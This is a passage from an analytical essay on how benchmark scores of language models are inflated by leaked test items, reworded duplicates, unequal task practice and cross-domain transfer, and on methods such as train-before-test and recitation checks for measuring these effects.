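| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
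| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The new tasks are harder by design. Their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and the grading is stricter. Harder tasks can widen the gap between stronger and weaker models even if no lab trained for the old ones, so the last column is not a reliable ranking of how heavily each lab trained for the old tasks.

Changes in rank are more informative. If scores depended only on general ability and difficulty, as in the formula behind the ECI, a harder test could widen the gaps between models but not reverse their order. SWE-2 fell from third place to last, but it had led the three models that overtook it by only about 3 points, so noise could explain some of the fall. The new set also covers more kinds of work, such as security patches, and SWE-2 may be weaker at those.

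### Models that recite the test

If a model reproduces a test item that was not in its prompt, that is much stronger evidence of a leak than a drop in its score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports such cases for models from three labs. Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real problem in an open-source Python project, and the model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests.

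OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over up to 15 turns, changing its approach between turns. Because GPT-5 could see the correct fix, a separate judge model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the task description and the fix, including line numbers.

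OpenAI gives examples but no rate, so its results don't show how much of any model's score came from memory. They also can't show that a lab targeted the benchmark, because the tasks come from popular public projects that many developers use as training data. Since all three labs' models had seen some of the tasks, the leak may have changed the models' ranking less than it raised their scores.

Flawed tasks proved useful for finding leaks. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and judged that 59.4% had serious flaws, such as hidden tests that required a detail missing from the description. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. That information came from outside the task description,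 but it could have come from the release notes, so it doesn't by itself show that the model had trained on the test.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer leaks there and no complete fix that a model could recite, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some tests are so strict that they reject correct work, and others are so loose that they accept incomplete work. Replacing a leaked benchmark can therefore introduce new measurement errors.

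More recently, R40 Research found that on Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 23.3% of its attempts, stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When R40 edited a task to contradict such a rule, the newer model kept following the old one. This test distinguishes skill from memory well, because a capable model that hadn't seen the original task would follow the new instructions.

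*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a partial replication in which an automatic judge looked for hidden rules in the models' work. It flagged Kimi K3.1 Pro on 9 of 63 tasks and Kimi K3 on 1. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 of 66 tasks. In one task, which asked for a harmonisation in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. A jump in Terminal-Bench score from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore be poor evidence of better command-line skills.

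The same paper tested four base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, let it continue writing after its answer, and searched the continuation for other items from the same test. They counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9.1% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K.

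To estimate the leak's effect on scores, the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. This overstates the effect, because ERNIE may well have been able to solve some of those items without having seen them. The paper's figures imply that ERNIE answered about 92% of the leaked GSM8K items correctly and about 86% of the others. On OpenBookQA, it got about 99% and 97%. The leak might therefore have added only a few points, unless ERNIE also trained on the items it didn't write out, which is quite likely if the whole test was in its data. The true effect lies between those few points and the paper's 16.6-point drop.

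Recitation can't detect everything, since a model may learn from an item without being able to repeat it. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, look at the model's confidence instead:

1. They measure how probable the model finds the text of a test item.
2. They put another item from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
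3. They repeat this for every item and report the share for which confidence fell.

Zawalski and colleagues test for contamination by checking whether an extra example helps a model predict text from a dataset. The example usually helps if the material is unfamiliar. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt its recall. On models with known training data, the method separated datasets in the training data from unseen ones almost perfectly. They then applied it to more than 40 recent models and found most of them well below the range that suggests heavy contamination. The method needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can seldom use it on closed models.

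A high contamination score can also result from training on questions similar to the test, even if the test itself never leaked. Fine-tuning a model on some questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, produced high contamination scores on other MMLU questions that the model hadn't seen. Training on synthetic questions of the same kind can have a similar effect. A high score therefore indicates that the model is very familiar with this kind of material, but not that it saw the test items.

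### Reworded duplicates

Developers usually remove test items from their training data by searching for matching strings of text, which misses reworded items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this reworded material remains in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve a test item, however different the wording, and they call training on such examples soft contamination.

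Researchers searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's published pretraining data and all its published post-training data for the closest matches to each test item, then had language models judge whether the matches were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The search also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data. Olmo's developers have since fixed this.

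Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false positives matter too, because an item counts as duplicated if any one of its 100 candidates is judged a duplicate. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of candidates, 63% of items without a duplicate would appear to have one. A second judge rechecked the positive cases, which should help. The MBPP result is safer, since 40% of the closest matches were judged to be duplicates. But many MBPP problems are standard exercises, such as flattening a nested list. A model could hardly learn Python without training on them, and it seems odd to call that contamination.

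To find out how duplicates affect scores, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of half the items in each of three benchmarks, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The changes below are in percentage points, and the ranges cover different ways of rewording the items.

| Benchmark (related benchmark) | Training items | Practised half | Held-out half | Related benchmark |
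|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| | reworded | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 | 0 to +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| | reworded | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 | −0.8 to +0.6 |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| | reworded | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MBPP, training on exact copies produced a large gain on the practised items and almost none on the rest, as one would expect from memorised answers. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, the held-out items improved as much as the practised ones, but the model's score on TrueDetective, a set of mystery stories, hardly changed. An analyst who compared only public with private MuSR items would find no gap and might conclude that the model had become much better at reasoning.

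That contrast is weaker than it looks, because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on TrueDetective, so the test may be too hard to detect a moderate improvement. The training examples also included worked reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so Olmo may have learned better ways of reasoning as well as the format. But fine-tuning on texts that resembled MuSR items without duplicating them didn't help, so exposure to similar subject matter can't explain the gain.

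The researchers then tested a lower level of contamination. From the MBPP results, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples each, including four reworded versions of every item in half of MuSR. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the held-out half than models fine-tuned without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, more than half of the difference arose because the uncontaminated model got worse during training.

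This dose may be unrealistic for MuSR. The rate comes from simple programming exercises, and Olmo's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR. Because the duplicates covered 125 items at once, they also made up 5% of the training examples. A developer that produced synthetic practice problems for a benchmark could easily reach that share, but accidental exposure might be much lower.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting the main benchmark alongside a second one from the same domain on which the model scores well above chance. If only the main score rises, the gain is probably narrow. A rise in both is harder to interpret, as the MBPP results suggest. *Gaperon* (2025) describes French-English models that their developers deliberately trained on benchmark test items. Some benchmarks outside that training mix also improved, by up to 17 points on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions.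 A gain on related tests makes it unlikely that a model merely recalled answers, but its developer may still have trained it on the main benchmark's test items.

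## Giving every model the same practice before the test

Varying the test shows how far a gain extends. An analyst who can train the models can instead keep the test the same and give every model the same practice beforehand. If one model leads only because it has already practised that kind of task, this should remove its lead.

Task familiarity is the part of a score that comes from practising that kind of question, whether or not the model saw the test items. Training on the test task means using any knowledge about a test's tasks during training. To address this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed train-before-test, which gives every model the same task-specific training before comparing scores.

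"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" expresses doubt that anyone can reliably detect or prevent training models for the tasks a benchmark tests, and compares the practice to athletes training at altitude. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers let everyone train this way rather than banning it.

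### Newer models against older ones

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models (models without post-training) from 2021 to mid-2024, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. These models are far less capable than today's, but the experiment is still the clearest demonstration of the method.

They estimated the computing power behind each model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters but only 2 trillion tokens, so it comes to a similar 8.4 × 10²³. They then fitted this formula to the scores on each benchmark:

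accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power, and c is the value of log C at which models begin to do better than guessing. Above that value, accuracy rises at the rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the lead of newer models over older ones with the same computing power. The researchers chose November 2023 because around then developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. Moving the date by two months in either direction didn't change the result.

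Newer models led older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the estimated difference on each benchmark was about half a point and not statistically significant. Older models gained a lot, some rising more than ten points from chance level, while newer models gained little, as one would expect if they had already had the practice. A test of 36 chat models showed the same pattern with a smaller initial gap.

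The fine-tuning settings might have suited older models better. To check, the researchers gave each newer model the best of five learning rates on MMLU and left the older ones with their original settings. The estimated difference moved from −0.5 to +0.5 points, which is still negligible.

The GSM8K result is less precise than the MMLU result. In a related regression on GSM8K, the newer models' remaining lead is 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so they could have kept a real advantage of up to about 6 points. On MMLU, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1.4 points.

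### Recreating the gap

If practice caused the lead, giving some of the older models practice should give them a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of older models on the practice data and compared them with the originals. They then gave both the copies and the originals the full common practice.

They also changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common-sense reasoning). Testers usually score these by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. The researchers then rewrote the questions in the style of MMLU, with lettered options. The table gives each gap in percentage points.

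| Comparison | Before common practice | After common practice |
|---|---|---|
| Older models with and without extra practice, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without extra practice, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, ARC in its usual format | 0.1 | not tested |
| Newer and older models, ARC as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models, HellaSwag in its usual format | 1.2 | not tested |
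| Newer and older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The format change is strong evidence against leaked test items as the main cause. A model that had memorised ARC should do well on it in either format, but the newer models led only when they had to pick a letter. Removing the lettered options from MMLU also cut their lead to less than a point. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but hadn't learned more facts for their computing power.

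Results on five harder benchmarks were more mixed. After the multiple-choice practice, the gap disappeared on GPQA and MuSR. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, it shrank by 40% and was no longer significant. It shrank by only 19% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and remained significant. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, it shrank by 33% after the maths practice and also remained significant.

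Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice didn't match these two tests well enough. For example, MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. So if a model still leads after every model has had the same practice, the reason may only be that the practice didn't match the test.

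### Sudden abilities that appear earlier

Giving every model the same practice also lowers the amount of pretraining computation at which abilities seem to emerge. Without extra practice, the older models scored near chance on MMLU until pretraining reached about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to improve at about 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a twenty-third as many. With more practice, smaller models could beat chance.

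Practice also made accuracy much easier to predict. A straight line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of computing power explained 63% of the variation before practice and 95% after it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that giving partial credit for near misses didn't remove the threshold on MMLU, so all-or-nothing marking wasn't the only cause there. Apparently, small models knew some of the answers but couldn't yet handle the format, while larger models had learned it without being taught. A domain score can therefore jump from near chance between versions of a model because the newer version has learned how to answer, even if its knowledge of the domain has hardly changed.

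### One scale after practice

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method much more widely in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models, each with at most 14 billion parameters, separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using training questions that came with the benchmark.

Kendall's τ measures how well two benchmarks agree. It is 1 if they put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they disagree on half the pairs. The average across pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after practice. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks disagreed on an average of 24% of model pairs before practice and 12% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

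The scores also became nearly one-dimensional. The largest principal component, which roughly tracks general ability, explained 70% of the variance before practice and 86% after. Among Qwen models alone, its share rose from 74% to 93%. If large models behave the same way, much of a domain residual reflects unequal practice.

To check whether fine-tuning creates this order artificially, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have trained on. For base models, the ranking on this test before any practice agreed well with the benchmark rankings after practice (an average τ of 0.78), so the order was largely present beforehand. Practice could still have erased some real specialisation.

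The choice of models and benchmarks probably makes the pattern look cleaner than it is. The largest model has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and a range that wide inflates agreement between benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks for anomalies in fine-tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models, so their result describes benchmarks on which practice helps.

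### Practice from a single labelled example

Both studies needed thousands of practice questions with answers. Many newer benchmarks have no such training set, so an analyst has to choose a substitute, and that choice can make one model's lead over another appear or disappear. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public reasoning datasets. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset.

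Their alternative, test-time RL alignment, uses the benchmark's own questions and needs only one answer:

1. The model repeatedly attempts a single question whose answer is known, and reinforcement learning rewards the correct attempts. This teaches the model the format of the task.
2. The model writes 32 attempts at each of the benchmark's questions, without access to the answers. The method treats the most common final answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it.
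3. The tester scores the model on the benchmark.

If 14 of the 32 attempts answer 7, 10 answer 12 and the rest are scattered, the 14 attempts receive the reward. This helps if 7 is correct and reinforces a mistake if it isn't. The single labelled question makes the model more likely to start with sensible answers. When Wang and Heckel left it out on a test of medical diagnosis, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses.

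Practising on the test questions could inflate scores, even without the answers. To check this, the researchers let models practise on half of MATH500, then compared their scores on the two halves. The scores were almost the same. Changing the single labelled example moved the score by less than 1 point, though other choices, such as the length of training, might matter more.

Wang and Heckel used the method to compare the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained further for mathematical reasoning. In published scores, these versions led by an average of 27 percentage points. After all the models had the same practice, the lead almost disappeared, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat several of them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs, kept a consistent lead.

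However, Wang and Heckel took the scores before practice from earlier papers and ran their own tests after practice, with answers limited to 3,072 tokens. Some of the change may therefore come from differences in test conditions. The token limit may also have lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill's score, if it tends to reason at length, in which case its real lead is larger.

A comparison of two Llama models also shows that the leads don't always vanish completely:

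| | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | OlympiadBench before | OlympiadBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6% | 40.5% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| Further-trained version | 50.0% | 46.3% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Lead | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

The base model is unlikely to have learned most of its maths in so little practice, so its initial score of 0.6% must largely reflect a failure to respond in the expected way. But the further-trained version still solves almost a third more olympiad problems than the base model on OlympiadBench, so its remaining lead is larger than it looks. The further-trained version's scores fell after practice, which suggests that the practice harmed it slightly or that the original paper tested it under easier conditions.

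### What the practice changes

Sometimes task familiarity just means knowing where to write the answer. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) studied why training models with reinforcement learning on maths problems also raised their scores on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science. The programs that mark such tests usually search the model's text for an answer. Some look only inside a "box" command, which is common in maths, and miss a correct answer stated in an ordinary sentence.

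Lyu regraded the outputs of four pairs of models with a program that accepts either answer format. The average gain from reinforcement learning fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the reported gain came from the format of the answers. Grading by other language models instead gave a share of 77%. The effect was almost absent in a pair of larger models, with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe. An analyst needs a model's full responses for this check, but not access to its weights.

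This can't be the whole explanation for the gap in Wang and Heckel's maths results. Lyu found that models put nearly all their answers in the box on MATH-500 (also written MATH500) and GSM8K, both before and after reinforcement learning. But the prompt can also lower a base model's score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 when they used the official chat format, which its base training hadn't included. Much of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it could already reach without that format.

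They also found strong evidence that the model had memorised many of the problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could do this at all. Practice on MATH-500 might therefore help Qwen models retrieve answers they had already seen. If the base model and its further-trained versions all remember the same answers, they could reach similar scores even if one of them reasons better. The Llama comparison suggests that memorisation isn't the only cause of the narrowing, though it involves just one pair of models.

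### Equal practice, unequal effects

Train-before-test assumes that the same practice brings different models to the same level of familiarity. This holds only if practice continues until it stops raising scores. For example, suppose two models would both score 50% with no practice, on a test where familiarity can add at most 20 points. One has already gained 15 of those points in training, so it leads 65% to 50%. With enough practice, both reach 70%. But if the shared practice adds only 5 points, they score 70% and 55%, and a reader could easily mistake the remaining 15-point lead for a difference in ability.

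Models can also respond very differently to identical practice. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse. Most of Qwen's gains disappeared on a newer maths test.

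Researchers still disagree about why. Memorised answers are one explanation, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports signs of the same memorisation in Qwen3-8B but not in the Llama and OLMo models it tested. But memorisation can't explain everything, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems.

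Experiments by Mao and colleagues raise a more serious problem for train-before-test, because giving two checkpoints the same practice widened the gap that earlier training had created. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one after a further 5 billion tokens of midtraining, which included data aimed at particular tasks. The later checkpoint initially led by 13.5% to 2.5%, or 11 points. They then trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards, and the lead grew on average to about 15 or 22 points, depending on which checkpoint had written the responses.

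Correct rewards, like random ones, can affect models unequally. Two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs after the same training with correct rewards. The difference between typical runs may be smaller. Still, earlier training can make a model learn much faster without changing its score. Equal practice would then reveal an advantage that the original scores didn't show.

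### What a vanished lead implies

If a new version of a model leads on a cybersecurity benchmark and the lead disappears after every model has had the same practice, a little practice was enough to remove the difference. This doesn't show that the developer intended the lead, or even trained on unusual material. Ordinary web pages contain multiple-choice questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that Llama 2's training data, which was mostly web text, included more of them than the more selective data used for earlier models.

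A vanished lead also doesn't show that targeted training was absent or unimportant. Every further-trained version in Wang and Heckel's comparison had received additional training for mathematical reasoning, and most lost their lead, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead. The comparison therefore showed which gains were easy to reproduce, but it couldn't distinguish targeted models from untargeted ones. The base model was also a maths model, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the maths training that all the models shared.

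The amount of practice needed to close a gap between models is more informative than whether the gap eventually closes. If one labelled example is enough, the leading model's advantage was probably little more than a better grasp of the format. If it takes 600,000 maths problems, the practice may have taught the other models maths, and the lead may have reflected a real difference in skill. An analyst could test the models after increasing amounts of practice and report how the gap changes.

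A lead that remains after equal practice is somewhat better evidence that the developer did something substantial, but it has several possible causes. The model may have learned from a stronger one or trained on a large amount of material from the domain, or it may be better in general. The practice may also have been too brief or too different from the test. To narrow down the causes, the analyst can compare the model's remaining lead in the domain with its lead in other domains after equal practice in those.

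### Models that outsiders can't train

Train-before-test is easiest with open-weight models. For a closed model, an outsider depends on the developer's fine-tuning service, if there is one. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and plans to stop accepting new training jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Tessl, a software company, wrote after the May announcement that business customers could still fine-tune some Gemini and Claude models through cloud services. Providers that offer fine-tuning may limit which models can be trained and by what methods, which makes it hard to know whether two companies' models have received equal practice.

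Putting examples in the prompt is a weak substitute. The models in the 2024 study saw five solved examples before each question, and the newer ones still led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Today's models are probably better at learning from a prompt, but no comparable experiment shows that examples alone make up for unequal practice.

The lack of suitable practice material is another obstacle. A lab may have trained its model on thousands of private security exercises, each with a working network and a program to check for success. Outsiders can't give rival models the same exercises, and a public substitute might be much less useful. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that proprietary data of this kind would be hard to correct for with their method.

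Wang and Heckel's method doesn't need a training set, but it doesn't suit the tests that matter most for current models. It relies on majority voting, which works when many attempts can arrive at the same short answer. Correct programs can look completely different, so counting identical answers doesn't show which code works. Wang and Heckel also haven't tried the method on agentic tasks.

Giving models the same practice also takes much more computing time than testing them. Fine-tuning the 56 old models took about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, compared with about 400 hours for testing them. On GSM8K with a very small model, Wang and Heckel's method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, while conventional fine-tuning took 32 times as long. Developers have the weights, private data and computing power to run such comparisons on successive versions of their own models,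 and could publish the results without releasing the weights or data.

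## How far training in one domain raises scores in others

A model that keeps its lead after its rivals have had the same practice probably has a real advantage, but that advantage may come from training in another domain. Finding a security flaw usually means reading code, so heavy training in programming could raise a model's cybersecurity score even without any security exercises. Conversely, if security exercises also make a model better at programming, its scores in both domains will rise together, and targeted training will look like general improvement.

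Transfer from another domain is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because the model's ability really has improved. A model that learned hacking skills from programming training will also do well on new questions and under matched test conditions. To judge whether programming training could explain the model's security score, an analyst needs to know how much of a gain in one domain usually carries over to another. Measuring this requires experiments in which the training is known.

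### One ability or many

In his Epoch AI essay on "Claudiness", Burnham describes two possible worlds that would explain why a single component accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. A developer can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because developers pay for all of that work at once, since customers want models that can do many things.

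The meaning of a domain residual depends on whether training carries over to other domains. If security training raised maths scores as well, it would leave no security residual. If nothing carried over, a security residual would directly reflect how much the developer had invested in security compared with its rivals.

Burnham suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for. In the deep world, general ability should predict scores on it about as well as on any other benchmark. In the contingent world, general ability should predict them poorly, and new models might do no better than old ones until developers started to train for the task. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make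 a collection of well-known unusual benchmarks favour the contingent view.

He considers Claude's uneven profile slight evidence for the contingent world. Labs' spending on specialised training environments may be stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive, since an environment built for one industry might improve a model in every domain.

### Pretraining text chosen to suit a benchmark

The largest controlled experiment on this question concerns pretraining. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Apple researchers trained models on web text selected to resemble ten benchmarks. Models trained on text chosen by an existing filter needed 2.1 times as much computing power to perform as well. The researchers also selected text for one benchmark at a time and tested the resulting 7-billion-parameter models on all ten. The table shows some of the scores, in per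 cent.

| Text selected to resemble | MMLU | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 53.0 | 25.3 | 50.8 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 42.2 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 28.7 | 15.6 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 54.1 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 27.7 | 21.7 | 59.8 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
| All ten benchmarks | 48.9 | 40.4 | 59.9 | 71.0 | 62.3 |

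Training on text chosen for WinoGrande gave nearly as high a HellaSwag score as training on text chosen for HellaSwag itself, but it left the model barely above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. Unfiltered text gave an average score of 56.0 across the ten benchmarks, and five of the ten selections made for a single benchmark averaged less.

Models lost less on other benchmarks when the researchers targeted all ten benchmarks together. In longer training runs, models trained on text chosen for the ten scored 66.5 on them and 44.2 on 39 other benchmarks. Models trained on text chosen for the 39 scored 65.0 on the ten and 46.4 on the 39. Models trained on text from the existing filter, which the researchers had not aimed at either set, scored 46.3 on the 39, so targeting the ten lowered scores there by about 2 points. Targeting five of the other benchmarks instead of one did not improve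 scores on the original ten, but adding more after that steadily raised them.

These losses are partly due to the experiment's design. Each model trained on a fixed amount of text, so every page chosen for one benchmark replaced another page. If a lab adds security material on top of its usual training, the model's scores in other domains won't necessarily fall.

### Reinforcement learning on a single subject

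Several groups have trained copies of one base model on different subjects to see what else improves. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four domains and tested it on all four. The gains are in percentage points.

| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
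| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Maths scores rose whichever domain the model trained on. Training on logic problems about people who always lie or always tell the truth raised the maths score almost as much as training on maths problems did. Logic and puzzle scores rose a lot only when the model trained on those domains. An outsider could easily guess from the scores which model had trained on logic, but the model trained on puzzles gained so much in maths and science that its gains look more like general improvement.

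Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar split using 3,000 problems from each of six domains and base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Scores in maths, code and science rose with training in other domains, while logic, questions about tables, and simulation (working out what a program will do without running it) mostly needed training in the same domain. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the base models had already learned a lot of maths, code and science in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning in almost any domain draws it out. Their design may favour transfer slightly, because they kept the checkpoint from each run with the best average across all the tests.

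Some of this transfer probably comes just from practice at answering questions. In the experiment by Yang, Wang and colleagues, the base model began at 8% to 11% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would score about 25%. Maths training raised the score to 19.6%, still below chance, so the model needn't have learned any science to improve. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with another model judging the responses, improved maths and code nearly as much as reinforcement learning on maths problems. If chat practice can do that, a rise in maths after training on code is weak evidence that code teaches maths. Leading models can already present an answer properly, so they have less to gain from this kind of practice.

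### How large a share carries over

A transfer share summarises such results by dividing the gain in another domain by the gain in the domain the model was trained on. In the table above, the share from maths to science is 9.0 / 25.7, or about 0.35, while the share from science to maths is 20.8 / 27.3, or about 0.76. Transfer in one direction is therefore a poor guide to transfer in the other.

The share of the gain that carries over also depends heavily on the choice of tests. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems alone. With reinforcement learning, the model gained an average of 26 points on four maths tests and 21 points on four other reasoning tests, a share of 0.80. But its score on one of the other reasoning tests, the planning test ACPBench, rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, and without that test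 the share is 0.36.

Huan and colleagues also trained the model on the same problems by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. Their best version of this did almost as well on AIME 2024, a maths competition, but quite differently elsewhere:

| | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
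| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

The fine-tuned version would show a much larger maths residual than the other, even though both were trained on the same problems. The same group surveyed more than 20 existing models and found a similar difference between the two methods. Residuals may therefore reflect the training method as much as the training data.

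Other studies found less transfer, or none. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of 18 open models before and after their developers applied reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the domains they were trained on and lost 3.19 points in others. These averages are rough, since eight of the models got worse even in the domains they were trained on, and three lost more than 23 points in other domains.

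Their controlled experiment is easier to interpret. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain (maths, code, or knowledge-heavy subjects such as law and medicine). None improved significantly across the other two domains combined, although maths training did help with code. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy subjects improved at maths and got worse in its own domain, so anyone judging by its residuals would have inferred the wrong kind of training. With maths training, the gap between maths and the other domains grew at first, then levelled off.

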